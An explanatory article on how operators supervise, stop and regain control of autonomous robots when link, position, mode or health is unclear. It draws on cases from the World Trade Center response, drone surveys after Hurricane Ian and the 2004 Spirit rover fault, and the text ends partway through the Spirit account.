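# Keeping and regaining control of supervised robots when their status is unclear

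## How a person supervises a machine that acts on its own

A supervised autonomous robot moves and works by itself while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. A computer makes the continuous small corrections that keep the robot on course. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Mars rovers work this way, as do many drones, some rescue robots and driverless taxis. The person responsible for the robot is its operator, whether steering it or only watching.

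Operators often cannot see the robot directly, so they depend on status information sent over a data link, such as camera images, the robot's position on a map, its battery level and its current mode. Some of this information can be missing, late or wrong, and the operator must then decide whether to wait, stop the robot or take over the controls.

### Moving, waiting and looking

The research began with mechanical arms. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern ones to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built pairs of arms for handling radioactive material in a sealed "hot cell". The operator stood outside and moved a master arm, and a slave arm inside copied the movement. Electric and hydraulic drives later replaced the mechanical linkage, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window, which let the operator sit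 any distance away.

A command to a machine on the Moon takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive, and the picture of its effect takes as long to come back. An operator who steers continuously under such a delay tends to overshoot, because the arm seems not to respond and the operator pushes harder. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between master and slave arms and found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a short movement without seeing its effect, stopped until the picture caught up, and then moved again. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait".

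The strategy is stable but slow. A task that takes T seconds without delay takes roughly T + n × d seconds with it, where d is the round-trip delay and n is the number of times the operator stops to look. Precise work slows the most because it requires more looks.

For a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) had three people, including himself, use a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and fit it into a narrow hole. Each person completed ten runs at each of four delays. Average times rose roughly linearly with delay, from 72–91 seconds with no delay to 230–287 seconds with a delay of 12.8 seconds. The added time equals 11 to 17 full delays per run.

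To reduce the waiting, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, proposed a computer-controlled unit at the far end that could make limited decisions under the operator's supervision. Suppose the operator sends the command "grasp the block". Touch sensors on the fingers detect contact, and the computer on the spot shifts and closes the fingers without waiting for signals to travel to Earth and back. The operator then waits through the delay once per command instead of once per correction.

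McCandlish had already tried a version of this with three automatic routines: one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block. While a routine ran, the computer ignored the operator's steering, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time. At the 12.8-second delay, one operator's average fell from 24 commands per run to 16, and the other's from 30 to about 20. Both found the work much easier, and one objected when he had to go back to doing it by hand.

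McCandlish looked for a saving in time and did not find one. One operator took 286 seconds with the routines and 230 without, and the other took 207 with them and 210 in his later manual session. With no delay, the routines made the task take about 50% longer. Two people and three crude programs are too few to settle whether local control saves time, and the programs themselves may have caused the slowness. The experiment does support a smaller claim than the usual one, that local control reduced the number of commands and the strain on the operator. Sheridan's later history adds that, even without delay, a computer at the site can react to a slipping object or a coming collision faster than a distant person can.

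Mars is too far away for teams to control a rover directly. Direct control with force feedback and live stereo video can tolerate a delay of at most 25 milliseconds, according to *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013), but a signal's round trip to Mars takes up to tens of minutes. Rover teams therefore send a tested sequence of commands, leave the rover to carry it out alone and read the recorded data afterwards.

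### What the supervisor does

By the 1980s the idea of supervisory control had spread from manipulators to aircraft, ships and power plants. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Their strict definition requires that the computer "closes a control loop", meaning that it acts, senses the result and corrects without asking the operator each time. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that turns an order into detailed movements without checking the results.

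A robot ordered to drive five metres may count wheel turns, or it may measure its progress against the walls. On a dry floor, both methods look the same on the operator's screen. On wet rubble, where wheels slip, a robot that only counts turns stops in the wrong place and reports success. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of control the machine is using, because everything the supervisor sees comes through the computer.

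They divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning, instructing (which Sheridan later called teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. A supervisor might, for example, need a tracked robot to search the basement of a collapsed office block.

Before the robot moves, the operator plans which rooms to search and in what order, how much battery to keep for the way back, and what the robot should do if it loses its radio link. The operator then instructs the robot by entering the plan into the computer as waypoints, forbidden areas and a speed limit. Monitoring takes up most of the time. The operator watches the map, the pictures and the battery, and makes small adjustments, such as a lower speed in thick dust, while the automatic control carries on. How long the operator can safely look away depends on the robot's neglect time, which is how long it keeps performing acceptably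 without attention.

Intervening means interrupting the robot's automatic control. For example, if the robot heads for a stairwell that its map shows as flat floor, the operator might halt it, back it away under manual control and give it a new route. An intervention can be as small as a changed waypoint or as drastic as an emergency stop. Learning comes afterwards, when the operator works out that the laser scanner misses downward steps and marks every stairwell as forbidden before the next run.

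These functions repeat at different speeds. The operator monitors and adjusts within seconds, takes longer to intervene and then give new instructions, and applies what was learned to the plan for the next mission. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis is often the hardest part when the robot's status is unclear. In the basement, a robot that has stopped moving may have hit an obstacle, lost its link, overheated a motor or finished its task, and each calls for a different response.

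### From teleoperation to full autonomy

In teleoperation, the operator steers the robot's movements from a distance. Goodrich (2013) cites Sheridan's classic definition, in which this control is "direct and continuous". Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places it at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other. Under shared control, the person and the computer act on the same movement at the same time. For example, the software may slow the robot near a wall while the operator pushes the stick forward. In trading control, one side hands the whole task to the other and may later take it back. Each transfer is a handoff. A handoff with a master arm can require a preparatory step, because the master arm and the robot's arm may have drifted out of alignment while the computer was in control.

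A fully autonomous robot completes its mission without human intervention. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, reported that rescue robots in use were either teleoperated or semi-autonomous, and that robots able to search a whole area and report their finds existed only as experiments. They noted that teleoperation places a heavy burden on the operator, who must interpret the video and steer without a break. But teleoperation also has uses that autonomy does not replace. In disaster response, its purpose is often to let a person see and act in a distant place in real time, so it should not be treated as failed autonomy, according to the teaching site Robotics Through Science Fiction.

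A robot's level of autonomy is how much it decides for itself at a given moment. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests options, then acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person objects in time. Near the top, it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it reports afterwards always, only on request, or only when its own program selects something to report. A robot at these levels can be working properly while its operator does not know what it is doing.

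Scales of autonomy levels are safer to use for describing a system than for guiding its design. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, warned in a discussion published by the National Academies that literal-minded students hear of a "level five" and try to build a system to match. In field robotics, the level also changes many times during a single mission, so designers must decide whether only the operator may change it (human-initiative control) or the software may too (mixed-initiative control).

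### The Hector interface

*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) shows how these levels look to an operator. It describes the open-source interface that their group at the Technical University of Darmstadt uses for wheeled, tracked and walking rescue robots. The interface combines a three-dimensional view of the robot in its surroundings with a dashboard of camera images, status displays and controls.

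The operator can work at three levels. In direct control, the operator teleoperates the robot with a gamepad, which has one setting for driving and another for the arm. In what the designers call high-level control, the operator orders single actions, such as driving to a waypoint or pointing the arm's camera at an object, and the robot works out the movements. In supervisory control, the operator gives the robot a whole mission, then watches the planned path and the task list. The robot may ask the operator to decide, for instance, whether a shape in the picture is really a victim.

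Operators mix the levels freely. To inspect a valve, one might order the arm to a good starting position and finish by hand.

During a mission, the operator can pause and resume, skip the current task, return to the previous one, or stop the mission. Pausing keeps the robot's place in the task list, while stopping resets it. The operator must halt the running program before making any change it does not provide for, such as adding an extra task.

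Fabian and von Stryk developed the interface over years of competitions, including the ARGOS inspection challenge, which their team won in 2017. A German rescue robotics team used it after a fire in a residential complex in Essen in 2022. Their conclusions about the interface are based on this experience, not on controlled comparisons with other interfaces.

### Stopping the robot

An emergency stop halts a machine quickly and keeps it from starting again until someone resets it. On most machines it cuts power to the motors, either at once or after a moment of controlled braking. Unlike a pause, it stops the robot regardless of the task or the robot's posture.

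Fabian and von Stryk advise against relying on the Hector dashboard's emergency-stop switch in critical situations. Its signal travels through ordinary robot software and an ordinary network, so nobody can guarantee that it will arrive. The physical stop buttons work without the dashboard, although it displays which ones have been pressed. An operator who loses the data link also loses the dashboard switch, so the robot needs a programmed fallback behaviour on board that works without outside commands.

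Standing still is safe only if the machine is stable without power and does no harm where it is. A quadcopter that loses power to its rotors falls. A walking robot may collapse, and an arm without brakes may drop what it holds. A tracked robot halfway up a staircase can slide or tip over. For these machines, the safe response is often a controlled action, such as hovering and then landing, sitting down, holding the load, or backing down to level ground.

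Where a robot stops also matters. A robot that stops in a narrow passage blocks it for rescuers, and one that stops in a radioactive room keeps absorbing radiation while its battery runs down. If the robot has to be reset by hand, someone may have to walk into the dangerous area it entered so that people wouldn't have to. Stopping also takes time. In McCandlish's simulation, the automatic routines halted all motion before starting the next step, and the heavy block sometimes drifted far out of position before it came to rest.

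So the operator needs to know a good deal about the robot before pressing the button.

### Five questions about status

A robot's status is unclear when the operator can't reliably tell whether the link is up, where the robot is, what mode it is in, whether it is healthy, or what it is trying to do.

If the link fails while the camera shows an empty corridor, the frozen picture looks exactly like a live one, and an operator may watch it for some time before noticing. Hector therefore shows the frame rate and the delay in the corner of each camera view. A link can also fail in one direction only, so that pictures keep arriving while commands get lost. Schneider and Wildermuth list buildings, metal structures and areas of high radiation among the places where radio becomes unreliable, and rescuers send robots into these places. A cable avoids this problem but can snag.

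Position errors are harder to spot. Indoors, without satellite navigation, a robot estimates its location from wheel turns, motion sensors and laser scans. If the wheels spin on gravel, the marker on the map may move forward while the robot stands still. Fabian and von Stryk found that the position estimate was often unstable on the rough ground of the RoboCup Rescue competition. Operators had trouble judging whether the robot in the three-dimensional view matched the real one, and they trusted it little when time was short.

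The Darmstadt team also encountered a classic mode error. Several times, an operator moved the gamepad stick thinking it controlled the arm when it was still set to drive, and the whole robot lurched into its surroundings. The collisions were minor. In response, the team made manipulation a separate mode with its own colour, so the entire interface changes appearance when the operator switches modes.

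A robot is seldom either fully working or fully broken. Fong and colleagues recount that the Mars rover Spirit operated for four more years after the motor of its right front wheel failed. A team that knows about such damage can adjust its driving to compensate, but a fault in the reporting can hide the damage. A failed temperature sensor, for example, can show a normal reading for a motor that is about to burn out, so the summary light stays green. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on the trust they place in a system, not the trust it deserves. Operators with too little trust lose time checking things that work, while those with too much accept the green light without question.

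A robot's intention is the easiest part of its status to misread. A rescue robot might lose its radio signal in a side tunnel and turn back towards the entrance, as its fallback behaviour prescribes. When the link returns, the operator might think a fault has sent the robot the wrong way and steer it back into the dead zone. Sheridan and Hennessy included a diagram that anticipates this case, in which a computer acts without explanation and the person mistakes a correct action for an error. People can just as easily miss a real error. Barshi, writing about aviation, borrows Dekker and Woods's phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for automation that forcefully does the wrong thing and gives no sign of it. Barshi argues that people cannot tell when to intervene if the machine is silent.

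The questions also depend on one another. Once the link goes down, the last answers to the other four gradually become outdated, and the operator has to reason from the robot's last known position and what it should do on its own.

### Why taking over is hard

Complete and correct information is not enough to prepare an operator to act. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for the combination of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator may read on the screen that the robot is tilted at 30 degrees and has 20 per cent of its battery left, but not realise that it can no longer climb back out.

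The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes operators less ready to take over. Her examples came mostly from industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, and they automate the parts they understand well enough to program. The operator keeps the rest, which means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

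People are poorly suited to both remaining tasks, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Hardly anyone can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour and still notice the rare event. Operators take over when conditions are abnormal, which calls for more skill than routine work does. But manual skill fades without practice, and an operator who has only been watching needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, the kind that almost never needs help, may require the greatest investment in training.

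She argued this without running an experiment. McCandlish had noticed something similar in 1966, when his operators first got their automatic routines. They assumed they now only had to press switches, although they still had to judge distances and timing.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. The study compared five levels of control: unaided work, advice only, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. When the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone, people who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had worked unaided. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others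 but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution. The study measured slower decisions in a desk task, which is quite different from supervising a robot that is sliding down a staircase.

If passivity is the cause, keeping people partly involved should help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) applied this reasoning to a dynamic control task, exploring intermediate levels of automation instead of assigning each job wholly to a person or a machine.

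In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond gathering and interpreting information and began to choose actions. An operator will therefore probably be slower to take over when a route turns out to be wrong if the robot picked the route and drove it than if the robot only marked possible routes on a map and left the choice to the operator.

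## Robots in the rubble of the World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001. A newly formed group, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), coordinated four teams of scientists there from 11 to 21 September, while there was still some chance of finding survivors. Robin Murphy led the team from the University of South Florida, which archived the video the robots sent back. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes which robots went into the rubble and how they performed. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) examines how people worked with the robots and lists 17 findings.

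The towers had collapsed almost vertically into a dense pile of steel. Rescuers thought anyone still alive would be in the basement, so they needed routes down through the pile. Most of the openings were less than a metre wide and still hot from the fire below. A camera on a pole could see about 2 metres in, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres. The robots found several sets of remains but no survivors.

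### Small machines on short runs

Only three robot models worked on the pile during those eleven days. Two of them, the micro-Tracs and the micro-VGTV, were made by Inuktun. Both were tracked, shoebox-sized robots weighing 4.5 kilograms, with a colour camera, headlights and two-way audio. A tether supplied their power and carried their commands. The micro-VGTV could also change shape and raise its front end to climb. The third model, Foster-Miller's Solem, was half a metre long and weighed 15 kilograms. It ran on batteries, received commands by radio and had a black-and-white camera on a tilting mast. Its rated top speed was 0.5 metres per second, compared with less than 0.08 for the Inuktun robots.

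The teams could bring only small robots to the site. They slept at a convention centre four miles away and travelled by bus, leaving behind any robot that did not fit in the luggage bay or on a seat. Operators carried the robots in backpacks for the last three blocks, then crawled over rubble and climbed down ladders to reach the opening. Several times, rescuers walked away because a robot took too long to start. The teams learned to keep the robots switched on so that they could provide a picture within two minutes of a request.

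CRASAR took robots out on eight shifts and used them on four of those shifts to inspect eight voids. The pile was often too dangerous to enter, and many rescue teams did not know what the robots could do. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and the longest visit lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. During one twelve-hour shift, the crew searched for 13 minutes and waited for most of the rest.

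Operators steered every robot by teleoperation. Neither the Inuktuns nor the Solem had an interface through which a computer could drive them. iRobot had earlier written software that let a robot called the Urban detect that it had flipped over and right itself, but the software did not run on the Urban's successor, the Packbot. In any case, federal rescue teams rejected the Packbot for use on the rubble because it was plainly still a prototype.

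Each robot needed two people, one to steer and one to handle the tether or safety rope. Mark Micire, a member of the Florida team, counted their actions from the videotapes. The handler pulled the line an average of 7.75 times per run to keep it from tangling, and another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the hole. The handler was therefore pulling more than twice a minute, and this produced a good part of the robot's movement. The averages rest on a small number of short runs, and someone had recorded over the tapes of two others.

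The Inuktuns had no odometer, so the crew also used the tether to judge how far a robot had gone, by how much cable it had pulled in. The Solem had an odometer, but the rough ground soon made its readings useless. In the damaged buildings nearby, operators of a robot called the Urbot had more success by resetting its odometer at intervals and measuring each stretch separately.

### What the operator could see

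The human factors researcher Keith Jones said in Vision Systems Design's *teleoperated search and rescue robot operators* (2011) that the robots "got stuck, a lot". Micire's review of the tapes found that the robot was either in the wrong configuration or high-centred, with its belly resting on a piece of rubble so that its tracks could not grip, for an average of 8.9% of a run. That is about 36 seconds in a run of average length. The figure excludes tangled tethers and broken tracks.

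Paper filled most of the voids, and the robots often sank into it. Something covered the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Even a clear picture showed the operator very little. An Inuktun's camera sat a few centimetres above the ground and faced forward with a narrow field of view. It showed no depth, so a small lump nearby could look like a large slab further off. It did not show the robot's tracks or anything beside them.

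If the operator pushes the stick forward and the picture stays the same, the robot may be high-centred, with its tracks turning beneath it. An obstacle may be blocking it from the side, which Murphy reports happened often. The tether may have caught on something behind it, or the video may have frozen. These problems look the same on screen but need different responses. More power may carry a robot over a low obstacle, but it won't free one that is high-centred, and it can tighten a snagged tether.

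Tilt is just as hard to see. The camera leans with the robot, so the image can look level when the robot is not, and the operator has to judge the angle from the surroundings. In an intact room, the floor and door frames show which way is up. In a collapsed building, they may be missing or lying at any angle, and the Inuktuns had no inclinometer to measure tilt. Operators worried most about flipping a robot, because none of those on the pile could drive upside down or right itself. It happened once, to the Solem, and the crew turned it back over by pulling on its safety rope.

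The poor view also led experienced operators to waste time. They spent about 10% of the Inuktun runs adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera's automatic brightness correction cancelled the change. They told the researchers they had been trying anything that might improve the view. In one void the camera passed three sets of human remains. Rescuers at the site watched the video repeatedly but identified only one set. Firefighters in Florida found the others when they later reviewed the tapes.

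CRASAR's *Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction* (2012) concluded that the robots had been physically good enough and that human-robot interaction had the most room for improvement. The records of the runs only partly support this. Heat probably softened one robot's rubber track until it came off, and a piece of metal jammed another's. A better display would not have kept either robot moving. In 2004 Murphy herself had stressed the need for mechanically better robots.

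### The loss of the Solem

The crews used the Solem once. On the shift of 16 to 17 September, a crane operator uncovered a network of three tunnels at Building 4. Everyone had to leave the area within 20 minutes, when the cranes were due to start again. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting the permits for a safe entry would have taken longer. The crew chose the Solem because it was faster than the Inuktuns and better at climbing irregular rubble.

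The radio link cut in and out for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes into the run, as the robot was returning to the entrance, the link failed completely. The crew estimated that the robot was 30 to 40 feet (about 9 to 12 metres) away. They tried to drag it out by the safety rope without being able to check whether it was wedged, and the rope broke. Nobody recovered the robot. In the later phase of the work, crews replaced the ropes with steel cables.

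Murphy's article attributes the loss to wireless dropout inside the rubble. EHS Today's *What Roboticists Learned From 9/11 Search and Rescue Efforts* (2002), a report on a talk she gave that year, says that the antennas shorted across some steel reinforcing bar. The two accounts are compatible, since a shorted antenna and a blocked signal would look the same to the operator. The robot was getting closer to the crew when the link failed, which fits a local cause better than distance alone.

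In either case, a small movement might have restored the link. Backing off the bar could have ended a short circuit, and returning to the last place with a good signal could have got the robot clear of a blockage. The operator could no longer order such a movement, and the Solem had no fallback behaviour for making one on its own. The obvious alternative to a wireless link at this site was a cable, and the same choice came up again at Fukushima in 2011.

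One of the Inuktuns got stuck when its tether caught on reinforcing bars on the way back up from a boiler room to street level. Because the robot had found a promising void, rescue workers shored up the opening, went in, and picked up the robot on their way. They had no such reason to go in after the Solem.

### Working out where the robot is

Real disasters give researchers little chance to take measurements, so they turned to training exercises and competitions. Jennifer Burke and colleagues (2004) studied video from five operators' runs and what the operators said to their teammates. The robots stood still 49% of the time. About half the operators' statements dealt with noticing things and making sense of them, the first two parts of situation awareness. Only 16% described the surroundings or connected the picture with something the operator already knew.

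The operators may have kept stopping because they could not make sense of the view. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers had not yet matched individual statements to the robots' movements. They also found that operators with better situation awareness talked more with their teammates about how to search and about the robot's position in its surroundings. Five people are too few to show whether this talk improved awareness or resulted from it. Holly Yanco and Jill Drury took up the same problem by studying how much time operators spent working out where the robot was.

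The case for a second observer has stronger support. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, cites experiments in which two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. She explained the gain to the magazine Emergency Management by saying that a second person reduces the mental load and catches things the first has missed. For example, one can concentrate on driving while the other thinks about what the picture means for the search.

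The ninefold figure applies to finding victims, so two people will not necessarily be nine times as good at noticing a failing link or a tilting robot. Extra viewers do not always help find victims either. In New York, several rescuers overlooked the same remains.

### Carlson and Murphy's classification of failures

Researchers needed a common way to compare a lost robot with a jammed track or a steering error. Carlson (2004) provided one in her master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, which Murphy supervised. She collected 44 examples of failure from 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and in urban military operations. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) covered 15 robot models and included the World Trade Center response.

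The classification separates physical failures, which occur within the robotic system, from human failures, which it divides into mistakes and slips. A mistake is a wrong action that the operator takes deliberately, believing it is right, while a slip is a failed attempt at the right action. By these definitions, the headlight adjustments in New York were mistakes, because the operators made the adjustments they intended but these could not help. Getting a robot high-centred counted as a slip.

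A failure is terminal if it prevents the robot from completing its mission, and non-terminal if the robot completes it late or less well. The loss of the Solem was a terminal physical failure. When an Inuktun shed its track, the crew had to suspend the search until a replacement arrived, so that failure was non-terminal if the search resumed.

Telling a slip from a mistake requires knowing what the operator was trying to do. If a robot drives into a wall, the operator may have pushed the stick too far, which is a slip, or taken a dark patch of wall for a doorway, which is a mistake. More steering practice might prevent the slip, but preventing the mistake requires a better picture or a range sensor. Nobody can tell which error occurred from a log that records only the collision.

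Overall reliability was poor. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reports a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours in the field. The range is wide partly because the result depends on what counts as a failure. Carlson found that the most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings. Short radio range in built-up areas was also a recurring problem. Among the human failures she examined, slips outnumbered mistakes. In two of the studies, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot, but in another study 94% of failures stopped the task until someone repaired them.

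If failures came at random, once every six hours on average, about 2% of seven-minute searches would end in a breakdown. But on the shift of 18 to 19 September 2001, a micro-Tracs and a micro-VGTV both broke down within 13 minutes of searching. Two crew members had to return to the convention centre for a spare robot, which they took apart to repair the others. One shift is weak evidence about the average, but it does suggest that the average is a poor guide to how often robots fail in hot steel rubble.

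### What "51 percent human error" means

In her interview with Emergency Management, Murphy summarised the cases in her book *Disaster Robotics*. She had reviewed 34 disasters and found 13 terminal failures, in which a robot's failure ended the mission. "In about 51 percent of the cases it was human error," she said.

In context, "the cases" are the failures, so the figure does not mean that operators made errors in half of all disasters or missions. Murphy writes in her paper on off-normal use that deployments have generally succeeded and that human error is responsible for over half of the failures. It is unclear which failures the 51% covers. It cannot be a simple share of the 13 terminal failures, because six would be 46% and seven would be 54%. She may have used a larger set that included non-terminal failures. The interview gives no total number of missions, so readers cannot convert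 the figure into a chance of failure per mission.

Murphy told the magazine that when she analysed the errors, she saw a designer who had not given the user the information needed for a better decision, so she does not place most of the blame on operators. For example, an operator who gets an Inuktun high-centred has made a slip under the classification, but the manufacturer had supplied no tilt sensor and no view of the tracks. "Human error" in these counts therefore describes the last step before something goes wrong, and training the operator may not be the best way to prevent the next failure.

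Murphy argues that an emergency always reduces what an operator can cope with, even if the robot and the task are familiar, because of lost sleep and the seriousness of the consequences. She took part in the response to the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii in May 2018, where a drone team made 28 flights by day and 16 by night, and at one point worked for more than 24 hours.

On the fourth day, a drone running an automatic mapping program took off and hovered, but did not climb to its working height or take pictures. The pilot eventually discovered that the settings still contained a forgotten altitude limit from an earlier flight on the mainland. Two days after the team's first night flight, a mapping mission had needed three attempts because the drone recorded no usable imagery on the first two. Murphy presumes that someone made an error in the set-up or the data transfer, and she links both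 episodes to lack of sleep. The team was observing itself and had no rested crew for comparison, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

A more dangerous episode occurred after Hurricane Michael in October 2018. Two squads were mapping neighbouring areas, and one had drawn its area over part of the other's. Their drones reached the overlap at the same time and height. One squad saw the other's drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. It was unclear whether the second squad ever knew how close the drones had come.

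More automation does not necessarily help an operator in this position. In *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Murphy notes that operators at disasters turn the autonomy off. She argues that they need reliable automation that shows what it is doing and whether it is likely to succeed.

### Drones after Hurricane Ian, 2022

The most detailed recent count of human errors comes from the drone squads that surveyed damage in Florida after Hurricane Ian. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres found 51 errors in the logs of 34 missions flown between 29 September and 2 October 2022. Only three missions had no errors, 27 had delays or poorer results, and four produced no usable data.

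These numbers measure data delivery more than loss of control. A mission succeeded only if the right images reached the incident commanders on time and in the right form. The most common error was giving files the wrong name or format. It affected 27 missions, and the data managers had to sort the files out by hand each evening. Ten missions, including six of those 27, lacked a requested file that records where the drone flew. Of the 51 errors, 13 came during preparation, three during the flight and 35 after it. No human error caused an aircraft to fail.

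The low error figure for the flights is weak evidence that the pilots were in full control. Murphy and Manzini, who managed the data, noticed errors mainly when the results came in. If a pilot lost track of a drone for a minute and then recovered, the logs would not have shown it. Tired squads also objected to being questioned, so the researchers could not classify the errors as slips or mistakes.

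The four lost missions are more relevant to unclear status. In one, the squad forgot to start recording and missed the lack of data in the check after landing. In the other three, a software bug moved the camera after take-off. The drone followed the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the camera no longer pointed straight down, so the images were useless for mapping.

The pilots could have seen this on their displays, because a view towards the horizon looks nothing like a view of the ground below. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the pilots trusted the automation too much and assumed that everything was working because the navigation was. That would fit the out-of-the-loop effects seen in laboratory studies, although nobody can confirm from the logs what the pilots were thinking or watching. Each of the three failures deprived the incident commanders of a day's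 information about a large area.

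## Recovering the Mars rover Spirit, 2004

In January 2004, the team running the Mars rover Spirit had far less information than the drone pilots in Florida, whose live picture would have shown them the fault. For two days, the team had to judge the rover's condition mainly from when it transmitted and when it did not.

Spirit landed on 4 January 2004, and its twin, Opportunity, was due to land on the other side of the planet three weeks later. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, ran both. On 21 January, its 18th sol, Spirit stopped sending data. A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Reeves and Neilson, two members of the flight team, later reconstructed what happened signal by signal in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (2005). JPL's first bulletin on the problem, a *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004) dated 21 January,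 confirms their starting date. JPL's bulletin of 5 February puts the start a day later, which must be a mistake.

Spirit had three ways to transmit. A steerable high-gain antenna carried most of the direct traffic but had to point at Earth. A low-gain antenna needed no pointing but was much slower. A separate UHF radio relayed data through two orbiters, Mars Odyssey and Mars Global Surveyor.

The rover began most communication sessions by itself, on a timetable the team had loaded in advance, so a missed session was a clue to its condition. The team could also command the rover to send a "beep", a short tone without data, through its low-gain antenna. A beep proved that the rover had received and carried out the command and could transmit.

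### 21 January: the weather in Canberra

The morning session began on time at 9:00, Mars time. At 9:11 the rover reported errors in the commands it was receiving, and at about 9:16 the signal dropped out, 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra, Australia, and blamed it again when an expected beep failed to arrive. When a session they had commanded for 11:20 also failed, they began to suspect the antenna or the radio hardware.

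At 12:45 controllers commanded a beep, and it came exactly as predicted. This showed that the rover could still receive commands at the normal data rate and respond. Certain serious faults make the rover switch to a much slower rate, so none of those fault responses had run.

Then a session scheduled for 14:00 over the high-gain antenna failed to start. The rover had sent its beeps over the low-gain antenna, so a badly pointed high-gain antenna would explain everything so far. The next relay session tested this idea because it used the UHF antenna, which needs no pointing. Odyssey received nothing, and the team dropped the pointing theory. The remaining possible causes were low power, overheating, a fault in the communication software, a faulty card between the computer and the radios, or computer resets.

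### 22 January: a radio with nothing to send

At 1:45 the next morning, Mars Global Surveyor picked up Spirit's signal as scheduled. The signal lasted 2 minutes and 20 seconds and carried only a repeating code with no data. Jennifer Trosper, the mission manager, said in Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) that "the UHF radio was on and nobody was home". The rover had woken on time and switched on its radio, but the computer had sent the radio no data.

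The next two scheduled sessions failed. The team listened at 11:00, when a rover short of power would have added a session, and heard nothing, which counted against a power fault. Finally, they sent a beep command at 7.8125 bits per second, the rate the rover adopts after a major fault, and the rover replied.

The reply restored a way to command the rover, but it made the diagnosis harder. Four conditions could have caused the change of rate, and the team had an argument against each:

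- Low power was unlikely, because the last readings had been healthy.
- The clock was working, because the rover had woken on time.
- The timer that reacts to a long absence of commands had not yet run out.
- A fault in the direct radio link to Earth, which the team called an X-band fault, should not have affected the relay radio.

Repeated resets could explain the loss of both links, but a reset does not change the command rate. JPL acknowledged in its 22 January bulletin that no single explanation fitted all the events. The team had also tried to reproduce the problem on the test rover in Pasadena, but that rover communicated without trouble.

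The resets turned out to have caused the X-band fault, which had seemed to be evidence against them. After an unexpected reset, the software no longer had a record of where the high-gain antenna was pointing. At the next session that needed this antenna, the software could not aim it, so it declared an X-band fault and changed the command rate.

### 23 January: resets, and a rover that would not sleep

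Two more beep commands failed in the morning. At 9:55, the rover started a scheduled session at 10 bits per second. It lasted ten minutes and delivered one garbled packet, which at first seemed to carry a date in 2053. The contents were worthless, but the time and rate of the transmission matched the X-band fault response.

The team now asked for 30 minutes of data at 120 bits per second. According to JPL's *Updated Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004), they sent the command at 13:02 Universal Time, and the reply began at 13:26. It repeated the same frame of data and stopped after 20 minutes. The team sent the request again, and this time the readings changed, showing that the computer had been resetting repeatedly.

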